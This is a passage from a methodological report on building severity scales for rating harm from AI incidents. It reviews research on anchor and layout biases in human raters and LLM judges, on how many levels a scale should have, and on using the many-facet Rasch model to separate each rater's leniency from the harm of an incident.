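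Another follow-up, *Bias in Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales* (1989), reports two studies in which researchers changed the anchors on just one of Murphy and Constans's scales and examined the ratings on other dimensions, some similar to the first and some not. The bias did not spread to those dimensions. The paper concludes that anchors of this kind won't have a substantial effect on performance ratings in organisations.

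That is only partly reassuring for a harm scale. If a rubric has separate questions about injury, money and privacy, a badly chosen anchor for money should not affect the ratings for injury and privacy. But many harm scales have a single question, so any bias in it affects the whole result.

### Does it matter if the rater can reread the text?

If the bias comes from memory, it should mostly disappear for an annotator who has the chatbot's answer on the screen. That seems likely for a short answer, but in a forty-turn conversation, annotators will probably rate from memory unless something makes them scroll back. Rereading also won't help someone who finds the one sentence that matches an anchor and stops there. An experiment could test whether access to the text reduces the bias by giving two groups the same long transcripts and misleading anchors, and letting only one group go back to the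 text.

LLM judges provide the closest existing evidence, since they have the whole text in the prompt when they rate it. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025, *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*) became interested in the problem while using a judge to score a financial advice assistant. When they added one example of a 4-point response to the prompt, the scores of unrelated responses shifted.

They then systematically tested how a scored example affects a judge's scores. Each question in two large test sets already came with a reference answer worth the full 5 points. The researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o take turns writing answers worth 1, 2, 3 or 4 points and checking that each one fitted its level. They put one of these answers in the judge's prompt, labeled with its score, and had the judge score a different answer to the same question. Three of the five judges (DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B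 and Qwen3-8B) tended to give scores close to the example's, apparently partly because they had just seen that score.

So a scored example can pull ratings toward its score even when the rater has forgotten nothing. This differs from Murphy and Constans, where the anchors came from the performance that people were rating, while the judges saw somebody else's answer. But the practical risk is similar, because if a harm rubric gives one vivid example, say at level 4, some judges may give too many 4s.

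Adding an example answer worth full marks changed 35% to 49% of the scores compared with a prompt that had no example, but the new scores correlated better with the reference ratings than those from any other version. Li, Dou and colleagues therefore recommend using a full-mark answer. This advice probably doesn't apply to the top of a harm scale, because a full-mark answer also shows the judge what a correct answer contains, giving it something to check other answers against, which an example of a catastrophe doesn't do. The nearest equivalent would be a harmless answer to the same request, which would sit at the bottom of the scale.

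### General or specific, three anchors or five

Psychologists worried about overly specific anchors well before Murphy and Constans. According to Byerly (2021), in *Will the Number of Behavioral Anchors Increase Rater Accuracy in Performance Evaluations?*, Borman suggested in 1979 that raters have trouble matching what they saw to very specific examples and would do better with more general ones. In 1981, Bernardin and Smith found that adding general examples significantly improved the quality of ratings. In that period, however, "quality" often meant an absence of leniency and halo, which Hoffman and colleagues argued is weak evidence of accuracy.

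The effects of wording and layout are also easy to confuse. For example, a comparison between behaviorally anchored and mixed standard scales may change both how specific the examples are and whether they appear in order. *The Effects of Scale Continuity and Behavioral Anchor Specificity* (Finley, 1975) describes an experiment designed to separate these effects. Supervisors rated employees on twelve dimensions using two of three forms: general anchors in order, general anchors shuffled, and specific anchors in order. Comparing the two general forms shows the effect of layout, while comparing the two ordered forms shows the effect of wording. A test of harm anchors would also need to vary wording and layout separately.

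Byerly tested whether the number of anchors affects accuracy. Raters watched six university lecturers on video and rated them on five-point scales with examples at either three points or all five. Byerly compared the ratings with experts' ratings of the same lectures and found no significant difference in accuracy. An earlier thesis by Iseral, on job interviews, found that five anchors improved ratings on one measure, how far raters went too high or too low overall.

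Byerly's result isn't strong evidence that the extra anchors are useless. About 204 people began the study, but only 77 reached the final analysis, 41 with five anchors and 36 with three. Raters were included if they correctly answered 12 of 36 very easy questions about things like the lecturer's gender and the lecture's subject. A study this small could easily miss a modest benefit, and some of the raters who passed may not have been watching very closely.

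The result also might not apply to harm. Someone who knows what a 3 and a 5 look like in teaching can probably imagine a 4, but the levels of a harm scale may differ in kind, which makes the gaps harder to fill in. If level 3 is a two-day hospital stay and level 5 is dozens of deaths, level 4 could be one death, a lost limb, or a hundred hospital stays. Writers can't safely leave that level blank, even though the managers in Spangenberg's study found that people disagree more about examples from the middle of a scale.

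### How many levels?

Adding levels lowers exact agreement even when the raters are just as good. Suppose two raters place every incident on a line from 0 to 100, and their positions always differ by 5 points. If the scale has five equal levels, each is 20 points wide. Away from the ends of the line, a boundary falls between their positions 5/20 of the time, so they disagree on 25% of incidents. With ten levels, each 10 points wide, they disagree on 5/10, or 50%.

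However, each disagreement is smaller on the longer scale. One level equals 20 points on the five-level scale and 10 on the ten-level scale, so the average recorded gap is 5 points on both (25% of 20, or 50% of 10). The five-level scale's higher agreement (75% versus 50%) is therefore not a good enough reason by itself to choose it.

Additional levels are useful if they separate cases that somebody needs to treat differently. If a company responds to levels 3 and 4 in the same way, it spends time arguing over the boundary between them without changing what it does. A researcher might still want that boundary to detect a small improvement between two models. Byerly reports that Lissitz and Green found in 1975 that reliability increases with the number of points on a scale but levels off after five.

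For LLM judges, the number of levels also affects position bias: judges can favor particular places in a list, regardless of which levels appear there. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six open-weight judges with the levels in ten different orders, arranged so that every level appeared equally often in every place. A judge without this bias would choose each place in a five-level list 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first place 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%.

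The researchers repeated this with two, three, five and nine levels. They measured the bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 when a judge chooses every place equally often and 1 when it always chooses the same one. For five of the six judges, the bias was lowest with three or five levels. For Gemma-3-27B, V was 0.172 with two levels, 0.066 with three, 0.114 with five and 0.220 with nine.

The increase in bias from five levels to nine is smaller than it looks, because the nine-level figures come from only two of the four datasets, and this judge was more biased on those two even with five levels. Recalculated for the same two datasets, its five-level figure is about 0.15, compared with 0.22 for nine levels. Five of the six judges are still more biased with nine levels than with five on these datasets. A judge that is less biased towards a position in the list doesn't necessarily choose the right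 level.

### The comparison of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test that also included human raters. Twelve graduate students and six models rated the same 150 items on 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 scales. The items came in equal numbers from six benchmarks, including one on toxic language and one on moral choices. The students used each scale in a separate session, about a week or more apart, so that they would remember less of their earlier ratings.

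The researchers averaged the students' ratings of each item, averaged the models' ratings, and compared the two with an intraclass correlation for absolute agreement.

| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| ToxiGen (toxic language) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice (moral choices) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| STS-B (similarity of sentences) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
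| SummEval (news summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA (truthful answers) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench (open-ended chat) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale ranked first overall and on four of the six benchmarks, including the two closest to harm rating. This is the best available argument for a short scale that both people and models can use, though it is weaker than these rankings suggest.

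The main problem is that raters could use fractions on every scale. A student who wanted to give 7 out of 10 could give 3.5 out of 5, so the 0–5 scale didn't force anyone to choose among six levels. The experiment therefore tested the range of the numbers, not the number of levels. The results also didn't get steadily better as the scale got shorter, since 0–100 did almost as well as 0–5 and 0–10 did worst.

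Some of the drop in agreement on the 0–10 scale may come from a few people. Li, Zhao and colleagues report results separately for the six male and six female students. The men's agreement with the models fell from 0.839 on the 0–5 scale to 0.751 on the 0–10 scale, while the women's fell only from 0.831 to 0.805. The men also agreed less with one another on the 0–10 scale. This is probably weak evidence about men in general, but it shows how much half of a small panel can affect the overall figure.

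Agreement with the students depended more on the model than on the scale. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-4o's agreement was 0.816 and Mistral-7B's was 0.596, while no model's agreement varied by more than about 0.07 across the three scales. Mistral-7B did best on the 0–100 scale. A team with a fixed testing budget would probably gain more by trying another model than by trying another range of numbers.

The researchers also converted each model's ratings on the three scales to a common range and measured how closely they agreed. Agreement averaged 0.949 for toxic language. For open-ended chat it was 0.740, and for Mistral-7B it was 0.479. So a developer can't always convert old 0–10 ratings to a new 0–5 scale by dividing by two.

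### The same words in a different layout

Human raters can usually cope when a scale's levels are reordered or relabeled but keep the same descriptions, while LLM judges are less dependable. Li, Dou and colleagues tested five LLM judges and found that listing the levels from 5 down to 1, or in random order, changed between 19% and 46% of the scores, with the descriptions unchanged. Replacing the numbers 1 to 5 with letters or Roman numerals changed between 16% and 52%.

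Some of those scores would have changed anyway, since judges can vary between identical runs even at a temperature of zero. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this for seven newer judges and found that 2% to 36% of scores changed on an identical rerun, depending on the judge and the benchmark. Li, Dou and colleagues didn't subtract this variation, so their figures overstate the effect of the layout.

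Kim and colleagues reversed the numbers on a five-point scale, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", and left the criteria unchanged. A judge that follows the descriptions should now give 1 to whatever it would have given 5 before. Subtracting the new score from 6 converts it back to the old scale, and the converted scores should match the original ones about as often as the scores from two identical runs match each other.

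The reversal usually changed more scores than repetition alone did. On the news summaries, Gemma-4-31B matched its own scores 97.7% of the time when it repeated the ratings, but only 80.8% of the time after the reversal. GPT-5.4 was less consistent on repetition, at 86.2%, but its agreement fell much less after the reversal, to 81.9%. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the reversal added more than two percentage points of disagreement in 30 of the 35 combinations, and the statistical evidence was clear in 25 of those.

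This problem may be worse for harm scales, because they usually give the highest number to the worst outcome, while most scales for chatbot answers give high numbers to good answers. A judge that partly follows the number instead of the words may then rate harm less accurately. The study didn't test harm scales, and it measured how often scores changed, not whether judges do worse with one direction. Rating the same incidents with the numbers reversed would be an easy way to find out.

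Kim and colleagues suggest, only as a hypothesis, that judges are steadier when they can check a criterion against a text. For most judges, reversing the scale's numbers affected ratings of whether a summary contradicts its article less than ratings of whether the summary is coherent. Safety is an exception. It was the second most affected ability in one benchmark, although its criteria were fairly explicit. Writing explicit criteria for harm is still sensible, but it may not be enough to make a model follow them.

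Telling the judge about the problem also doesn't seem to help much. When Xu and colleagues added an instruction to ignore the order of the levels, 99% of the bias remained. Rewriting the list as ordinary prose increased the bias by 21%. Adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, worked best and reduced the bias by about a third. This fits with Li, Dou and colleagues' results if the danger comes mainly from showing a judge a single example, although no one has tested that explanation directly.

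Averaging over several layouts is more reliable but requires more model runs. Xu and colleagues found that, for judges that benefited at all, averaging over three orders improved agreement with humans about two-thirds as much as averaging over ten. Running the same order ten times improved it only 8% as much, so most of the benefit comes from varying the order. Kim and colleagues averaged the normal and reversed scores, and agreement with human ratings rose in 13 of 14 comparisons, though usually by only 0.01 or 0.02. Averaging can also produce a score between levels, such as 3.5, so the rubric needs a rule for assigning it to one.

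### Four ways to describe a level

Suppose a draft rubric describes level 3 as "significant harm to users". The writers could replace that phrase with better adjectives, examples, numbers, or a statement of what separates level 3 from level 2.

Statements about the boundary between levels are the least familiar of these, but financial regulators have published a set of them. The Financial Stability Board's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025) is a standard form for banks and other financial firms to report operational failures, including cyberattacks. Its severity scale has six levels, from "nil" to "extreme", with a short statement of what changes between each level and the next. For example, an incident goes from low to medium when the firm invokes its crisis management arrangements, and from medium to high when the crisis reaches the firm's most senior level.

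The Board uses "severity" for how significant and urgent the firm considers the incident, and "impact" for the consequences, so this scale doesn't measure the severity of harm. If a harm scale copied these levels, an incident would rank high because the firm had treated it as a crisis, and a firm that never declared a crisis would never have an incident rated serious.

The Board's scale for financial impact is a better model. A loss goes from "moderate" to "substantial" when the firm can no longer absorb it, and from "substantial" to "severe" when the firm can't function adequately without outside intervention. Because neither boundary is a sum of money, a loss that a large bank could easily absorb could put a small one at the top of the scale, which makes sense if the scale is meant to measure damage to the firm.

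A question about how people ought to respond may still be useful. In two experiments with videotaped people, Cambon and Steiner compared scales that described a person's own behavior ("always admits his own mistakes") with scales that described how others would treat that person (someone people go to for an objective opinion). The scales about others' reactions were better for telling people apart, while the scales about the person's own behavior were better for separating that person's strengths from their weaknesses. By analogy, "Would this justify waking the response team?" might help to rank incidents, while descriptions of the damage would be better for recording what kind of harm each one did. People on video are very different from AI incidents, so these results only justify testing such a question.

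Now suppose the 300 customers in the refund case can all get their $40 back by filling in a form on the shop's website. The table shows four versions of the boundary between levels 2 and 3.

| Type of anchor | Level 2 | Level 3 | Rating of the refund case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | Minor, inconvenient harm | Moderate, considerable harm | 2 or 3 |
| Examples | A wrong refund rule costs a customer $40 | Bad advice about a medicine puts a user in hospital for two days | Probably 2 |
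| Numerical criteria | Total losses under $1,000 and nobody needs medical treatment | Total losses of $1,000 to $100,000, or one to ten people need treatment | 3 |
| Boundary statement | Everyone affected can put the harm right alone | Go up to 3 if anyone needs outside help to put the harm right | 2 |

Adding "considerable" to "moderate" makes the anchor longer but no more exact, because raters still have to decide what the adjectives mean. One rater considers $40 inconvenient, another considers $12,000 considerable, and both have followed the rubric.

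With the examples, most raters will probably choose level 2, because both the case and the anchor are about a wrong refund rule. Level 2 is a reasonable answer, but that resemblance is a poor reason for choosing it. If the shop instead rejects every claim, and customers get their money back only after a consumer agency steps in, the case becomes level 3 under the boundary statement. It still resembles the refund anchor just as closely, so a rater who judges by resemblance may well stay at 2. This is the kind of pull that Murphy and Constans found, in a case where the rater has all the facts.

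Raters don't have to decide whether to count the loss per person or in total, because whoever wrote the rubric already chose the total. A limit of $100 per person would have given level 2. The numbers also create a sharp cutoff. At $40 each, 24 customers lose $960 and stay at level 2, while 25 lose $1,000 and move up. Any scale with levels has cutoffs, and at least this one is visible to everyone. A more serious problem is that a news report may say only that "many customers" lost money. Raters then have to guess the number, and the precise rule makes it hard to see that they guessed.

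Numbers can also make very different harms look equal. If 300 people lose $40 each, the total is the same as if one pensioner loses $12,000, but the pensioner may be unable to pay the rent. The boundary statement separates these cases because the pensioner would probably need help and the 300 people would not.

The boundary statement has the opposite weakness, since it ignores how many people the harm reaches. If the mistake affected three million customers who could all still use the form, the total would be $120 million and the rating would still be 2, though most people would want a higher level. The rubric would need a second rule, perhaps that an incident goes up one level when it affects more than 10,000 people. The phrase "outside help" also needs a definition, because some raters would count a phone call to the bank and others only a doctor or a lawyer.

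None of the experiments in this section compared boundary statements with the alternatives, so the argument for them rests on how raters use them. A rater hesitating between two levels already knows roughly how bad the case is and needs to know what would put it in the higher level. The rater can't learn that from a description of a typical level 3 case, especially when the case being rated isn't typical.

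The most promising approach is probably to write a boundary statement for each pair of neighboring levels, with numbers where the facts are usually available, and add a few examples that show how the rule applies. The examples should include pairs that look alike but belong at different levels, such as the refund error that customers can fix themselves and the one that needs a consumer agency to fix. A rater who has seen both is less likely to put every refund case at level 2. For an LLM judge, the examples should also cover more than one level, given what happened when judges saw a single scored answer.

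Boundary statements also make disagreements easier to investigate than words like "considerable" do, because they give the team a specific question to ask. If one rater gives a case 2 and another gives it 3, the team can ask each of them whether anyone needed outside help. The raters may have read the facts differently, or they may disagree about what counts as help, in which case the team can correct the definition before anyone rates the next incident.

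## How can a rater's tendency to rate high or low be separated from the harm itself?

Even when two raters agree on what counts as outside help, one may be quicker to decide that somebody needed it. Suppose Dana's ratings of 200 incidents from one company average 2.4, and Ben's ratings of 200 incidents from another average 3.4. You can't tell from the averages alone whether Ben's company caused worse harm or Ben rates everything a level higher than Dana would.

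The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989, can separate a rater's tendency to rate high or low from the harm of an incident by estimating both together for all raters and incidents. It extends Georg Rasch's earlier work on tests.

### The four terms

The Rasch model works with the odds of one level over the level below it. If a rater is three times as likely to give an incident level 4 as level 3, those odds are 3. The natural logarithm of the odds depends on four terms:

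log(chance of level k / chance of level k − 1) = incident's position − question's difficulty − rater's term − category threshold for level k

The incident's position is how harmful it is on a continuous scale, which is what the team wants to find out. The question's difficulty is how much harm it takes to get a high rating on it. For example, "Did the incident endanger lives?" is more difficult than "Did the incident inconvenience anyone?" If the rubric has only one question, this term isn't needed.

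The rater's term measures how reluctant the rater is to assign a higher level. Because the term is subtracted, a rater with a high term gives lower levels than other raters, and a rater with a negative term gives higher ones. If Ben really does rate everything higher than Dana, his term is lower than hers.

The category threshold is the point at which level k becomes more likely than the level below it when the rater and question terms are zero. Each boundary between levels has its own threshold, so the levels can differ in width. All four terms are measured in logits, the unit of log-odds.

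### What a difference of 0.61 does

Suppose a rubric has one question, with thresholds at −3, −1, 1 and 3, and an incident is at position 1. For a rater whose term is 0, the log-odds of level 4 over level 3 are 1 − 0 − 1 = 0. That means odds of 1, or a 50% chance of the higher level if the rater is choosing between those two.

A second rater has a term of 0.61, so the log-odds are −0.61. That divides the odds by 1.84 (the exponential of 0.61), leaving 0.54, so the chance of the higher level is 0.54/1.54, or about 35%.

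Repeating this at all four boundaries gives each rater's chance of choosing each level:

| Rater's term | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 6% | 44% | 44% | 6% |
| 0.61 | 0.5% | 14% | 54% | 30% | 2% |

If a company sends every incident rated 4 or above to its response team, the first rater sends this incident half the time and the second sends it 32% of the time. The same difference between raters hardly matters for an incident far from the boundary. If the first rater had a 98% chance of choosing level 4 over level 3, the second would still have a 96% chance.

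The Rasch model treats a 5 from a rater who gives many 5s as weaker evidence of a catastrophe than a 5 from a rater who rarely gives them. This is an advantage over subtracting a level from every rating by someone who tends to rate high, which would turn all of that rater's 5s into 4s, including any that would have been 6s on a longer scale.

### Why raters need incidents in common

Software estimates the terms by finding the values that make the actual ratings most probable. For Dana and Ben, no single set of values is best. If the analyst adds 1 to the position of every incident Ben rated and 1 to Ben's term, the changes cancel and the predicted ratings stay the same. Zupanc and Štrumbelj (2018), in *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*, faced the same problem with a related model of exam marking and concluded that at least some essays need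 marks from two or more raters. If Dana and Ben rate the same 20 incidents and Ben's ratings are about a level higher, most of the gap between the two companies comes from Ben's tendency to rate higher.

Even when raters score shared incidents, the analyst could add the same number to every rater's term and every incident's position without changing the predicted ratings. Zupanc and Štrumbelj remove this ambiguity by making the raters' biases sum to zero, so each rater's term is relative to the other raters. If all of them rate harm too low, the Rasch model won't show it, and the team needs expert reference ratings to detect it.

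Raters don't all have to rate the same incidents, as long as a chain of shared ones connects them. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, planned such a chain for the Measuring Hate Speech corpus of 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. They recruited 11,143 annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each annotator rated six comments from a shared reference set and 20 from the main collection, where every comment went to four annotators. Each annotator's batch ranged from mild to extreme.

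The annotators answered ten questions about each comment. They rated its sentiment and how respectful, insulting or humiliating it was. They also judged whether it called the group inferior, attacked or defended the group, dehumanized people, called for violence or called for genocide, and whether it was hate speech overall. Most questions had five possible responses, for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The corpus measures what a comment expresses, not the harm it causes, but its order from insult to genocide resembles a harm scale.

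The annotators did not agree closely. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.5 on the questions in their original form. Yet Kennedy and colleagues estimated the reliability of the comments' positions at 94%, enough to distinguish five or six bands of hatefulness. The two results are compatible because the Rasch model removes differences between annotators that lower alpha and pools about 40 answers per comment, ten from each of four people. The 94% is probably somewhat too high. The calculation treats the answers as independent, but they provide less evidence if an annotator's overall impression influences all ten (halo).

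### Nine language models on the human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, gave the same ten questions to nine LLMs. They first estimated the comments' positions and the questions' difficulties from the human ratings, then held those values fixed while estimating the LLMs' rater terms on 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 human annotations. The table also gives each LLM's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability.

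| LLM | Rater's term | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 | 47.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 | 57.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 | 41.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 | 46.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 | 51.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 | 38.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.27 | 14.5 |

All nine LLMs had terms below the median human's, so each was more inclined than the typical annotator to choose the more hateful response. Averaging the nine would not remove this offset, because all nine deviate in the same direction. The LLMs also differed from one another. Where GPT-5.4 is equally likely to choose either of two neighboring responses, Llama would choose the more hateful one about 75% of the time.

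More capable LLMs tended to have higher terms, closer to that of the median human. Across a larger set of 33 LLMs, the correlation between term and Intelligence Index was 0.52. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that changes in training, the spread of reasoning models or better judgment could explain it. The index accounts for only about 27% of the variation, and 25 of the 33 LLMs came from four companies, so they are not independent cases. A developer would still need to measure a new judge's term instead of predicting it from the judge's capability.

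Sachdeva and Boudol also fitted the Rasch model to the LLMs' ratings alone, as a developer without human annotators would have to do. Across 5,990 comments, the resulting positions had a rank correlation of 0.916 with the human ones, so people and LLMs put the comments in nearly the same order.

The questions lined up less well between humans and LLMs. Questions about respect and insult had similar spacing on both scales, but the LLMs needed a much more extreme comment before they would agree that it was dehumanizing, violent or genocidal. One comment described violence against disabled people. About 88% of both humans and LLMs considered it violent, but 75% of humans also considered it genocidal, compared with one of the nine LLMs (11%). Another comment swore at an immigrant and told the person to learn the language; 65% of humans and 22% of LLMs considered it dehumanizing. Sachdeva and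 Boudol think the LLMs read the most serious questions more literally, while calling almost any negative remark near a group's name "hate speech".

A single adjustment per rater can't describe both a readiness to label content hate speech and a reluctance to give the most severe ratings. When Sachdeva and Boudol gave each LLM a separate adjustment for each question, 30 of the 90 adjustments were statistically significant. All nine LLMs were even quicker to say "hate speech" than their overall adjustments predicted, and they were generally slower than predicted to report dehumanization, violence and genocide. Models also avoided the top level in *StereoTales*, another comparison of human and model ratings. If an LLM judge of AI incidents behaves this way, lowering all its ratings to correct the average could make its ratings of minor incidents more accurate and its ratings of the worst incidents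 less accurate.

### Question order and target group

The term for a rater's tendency to rate high or low is useful only if it stays the same when irrelevant things change. To test this, Sachdeva and Boudol moved the genocide question from near the end of the prompt to the beginning. Most LLMs then became less likely to choose the more hateful response. The change was statistically significant for the four LLMs with the lowest capability scores: Grok 4.1, MiniMax M2.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B.

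Among those four, the shift divided the odds by between 1.31 (MiniMax) and 1.84 (GPT-OSS). The paper describes GPT-OSS as "roughly half as likely" to raise its rating. Its odds did fall by roughly half, but in the worked case this lowers the chance from 50% to 35%, not to 25%. The new prompt also left out the dehumanization question's example about comparing people to animals, so order wasn't the only thing that changed.

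Asking each question in a separate prompt left most LLMs' terms similar, but MiniMax's fell from −0.40 to −1.03, a change about as large as the effect of question order on GPT-OSS. A team that measures a judge's offset with one prompt therefore can't assume the offset still applies after rearranging the rubric.

The offsets also depended on which group a comment targeted. Sachdeva and Boudol estimated a separate adjustment for each pairing of nine LLMs with 14 groups, and 82 of the 126 adjustments were significant. All nine LLMs found hate more readily than expected in comments about Muslims, and most did so in comments about Jewish people. They generally found it less readily in comments about gay people. For comments about Black people, the less capable LLMs found hate more readily than expected, while the more capable ones generally found it less readily.

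"Expected" here means expected from the human positions, so these results don't establish whether the LLMs or the human annotators were biased. Sachdeva and colleagues report that more than 80% of the human annotators identified as white, and they cite an analysis of the same corpus in which annotators were more likely to see hate in comments about groups they belonged to. An LLM that is quick to flag anti-Muslim comments may be oversensitive, or the human annotators may have missed some of the hostility. Someone with relevant knowledge would have to read the comments to decide.

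### When a level is never the likeliest choice

Category thresholds should normally rise with the levels, so that as incidents get worse, the most likely rating moves from 1 to 2, then to 3, and so on. If a threshold is lower than the one before it, the thresholds are disordered, and at least one level is never the most likely rating, however harmful the incident.

Winsteps' *Disordered Rasch-Andrich thresholds*, a help page for the software that Sachdeva and Boudol used, shows how thresholds become disordered, with numbers that also work for a harm scale. Suppose raters give 1,000 ratings to equally harmful incidents: 500 at level 3, 10 at level 4 and 490 at level 5. If those incidents are at position 0, the threshold for level 4 is log(500/10), or 3.9, and the threshold for level 5 is log(10/490), or −3.9. As harm increases, the most likely rating goes straight from 3 to 5.

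In Sachdeva and Boudol's LLM ratings, the thresholds were in order for sentiment, respect, humiliation and attacking or defending. Insult and inferior status each had one step out of order. The thresholds for dehumanization, violence and genocide had no general order.

Agreement statistics would not have shown this, because raters can agree well while all of them ignore the middle of a scale. Its five levels then distinguish no more than two or three would. On the 70 reference comments, the LLMs' alpha was 0.758 for violence and 0.723 for dehumanization, both higher than the humans' (0.697 and 0.553). Genocide is a weaker example, because the LLMs' alpha was only 0.547.

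Specialists disagree about whether disordered thresholds are a fault. Sachdeva and Boudol describe them as miscalibration. In *The Rasch Rating Model and the Disordered Threshold Controversy*, Adams, Wu and Wilson (2012) argue that they do not necessarily indicate a problem, since they only reflect how many ratings fall in each category. Others insist that disordered thresholds mean the levels are not working in their intended order.

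Linacre (1999) supports Adams and colleagues with a demonstration in *Category Disordering (disordered categories) vs. Threshold Disordering (disordered thresholds)*. He took ratings of patients on a seven-level scale of how well they function and swapped the numbers of levels 1 and 2, which put the scale in the wrong order. The thresholds stayed in order, but the average position of the patients at each level no longer rose from level 1 to level 2. He then took the correctly numbered ratings and deleted every other one at level 2. This disordered the thresholds, although the meaning of the levels had not changed.

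A team can check whether its levels are in the right order by comparing the average position of the incidents at each level. Disordered thresholds suggest that a level is narrow or that raters skip it. This could plausibly explain the LLM results too, because a comment usually either calls for killing people or doesn't, which leaves little use for "neither disagree nor agree". The same LLMs might use the levels of a harm scale more evenly, because those levels describe different amounts of harm.

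### When to merge levels

The usual remedy is to merge a level with its neighbor and fit the Rasch model again. When this was done with the human ratings in the hate speech corpus, sentiment and respect kept five levels, insult and attack-or-defend went down to four, humiliation to three, and inferior status, dehumanization, violence, genocide and overall hate speech to two. Alpha rose on every question. Some of that increase may come from having fewer levels to disagree about, rather than from a better match between the levels and people's judgments.

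In *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026), the "slightly disagree" level of a seven-point questionnaire seems safe to merge with "disagree". The thresholds around it were disordered for 18 of the 20 questions, and respondents chose it less often than either neighboring level, for example in 58 of 1,527 answers on one part of the questionnaire. Few readers of the results would mind losing the distinction between the two levels.

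The case for merging levels was weaker in *DRIVE-T* (2025), where raters judged the difficulty of tasks about charts on six levels. The last two thresholds were 0.88 and 0.83, a reversal so small that another batch of ratings might well have undone it. The researchers merged the top two levels and also the bottom two, whose thresholds were in order. Bradley and Massof, in *Method of successive dichotomizations*, object to such practices in general. They consider disordered thresholds an undesirable property of the statistical model and criticize the advice to manipulate data until the thresholds are in order.

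In *Guidelines for Rating Scales and Andrich Thresholds* (1997), Linacre recommends at least ten ratings at each level, because thresholds estimated from fewer are unstable. He also suggests merging a level with the one below if its average position is lower than that of the level below. Adjacent thresholds should ideally be 1.4 to 5 logits apart, though the minimum is smaller on longer scales. The upper limit is there because a very wide level no longer separates different cases. He offers these recommendations as guidance, says that what to do about narrow levels depends on the scale's purpose, and warns that every merger loses information.

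When a harm scale's thresholds are disordered, the decision to merge levels should usually depend on the scale's purpose. Suppose that in one quarter's incidents, nearly every fatal failure killed more than ten people, so raters hardly ever used level 4 (up to ten deaths). The thresholds might well be disordered. Merging level 4 into level 5 would put a house fire that killed one person alongside a dosing error that killed dozens. If level 4 were merged into level 3, a death would no longer reach the response team. The scale should keep level 4, and the test set should include more cases of it. If raters skip level 2 and nobody acts differently on levels 1 and 2, merging them loses little.

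Merging old ratings into fewer levels also doesn't prove that a shorter scale will work when raters use it. Testing that takes new ratings, as in a study that Linacre's page summarizes. Ratings from 330 schoolchildren on a ten-point scale fitted four levels better than ten, so the researchers gave a four-point version to 668 other children, whose answers had the same structure.

### What a rater's term can't correct

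The Rasch model gives each incident one position, which assumes that all the questions measure the same underlying thing. That is fairly plausible for hate speech, since every pair of questions in the corpus had a positive correlation, from 0.31 up to 0.93 for violence and genocide. It is much less plausible for a harm rubric with separate questions about injury and money. A scam that empties a family's savings and a fall that breaks someone's wrist might both end up in the middle of a combined scale, although only the scam is financially grave. A single offset also can't describe a rater who takes money more seriously than injury, because that rater would be high on the money question and low on the injury question. Fitting a separate model to each question avoids these problems but needs more ratings.

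Raters can also use the same word for different concepts, as the humans and LLMs apparently did with "genocide". The usual check is a fit statistic, which compares how erratic a rater's answers are with what the Rasch model predicts. The hate speech corpus excluded annotators who had poor fit or extreme severity terms, worked too fast, or failed other checks. This removed about a quarter of them, leaving 8,472 of 11,143. Many of those removed were probably careless, but someone with a coherent but unusual idea of hate speech could also fit badly. A harm team should ask such a rater for reasons before deleting the ratings, in case the rubric needs correcting.

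Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, studied the disagreement that remains after the Rasch model removes offsets. They used the 1,600 news summaries from Narayanan's study, with ratings for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. They fitted one Rasch model to the eight human raters and another to 17 small open-weight LLMs. For every summary and question, they measured the average distance between the ratings and the fitted model's predictions. A large distance means the item was hard to rate even after allowing for the raters' habits.

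The human and LLM estimates of the summaries' quality had a rank correlation of 0.37, but their estimates of the leftover difficulty had a correlation of only 0.09. When Cong and colleagues compared the three human experts with the seven largest LLMs, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69, while the one for difficulty stayed at 0.09. LLMs had particular trouble judging whether a summary was consistent with its article, and people had more trouble with coherence.

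An LLM judge with a good overall correlation may therefore be least predictable on cases that people find easy, so having humans review only the cases that people find difficult could miss many of its errors. But the correlation of 0.09 is probably too low, because the leftover for each item is an average over as few as three people, and noise in those averages weakens any correlation. All the LLMs had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and stronger judges might share more of people's difficulties. The study also provides no evidence on whether thresholds are disordered, because its software forced them to be in order.

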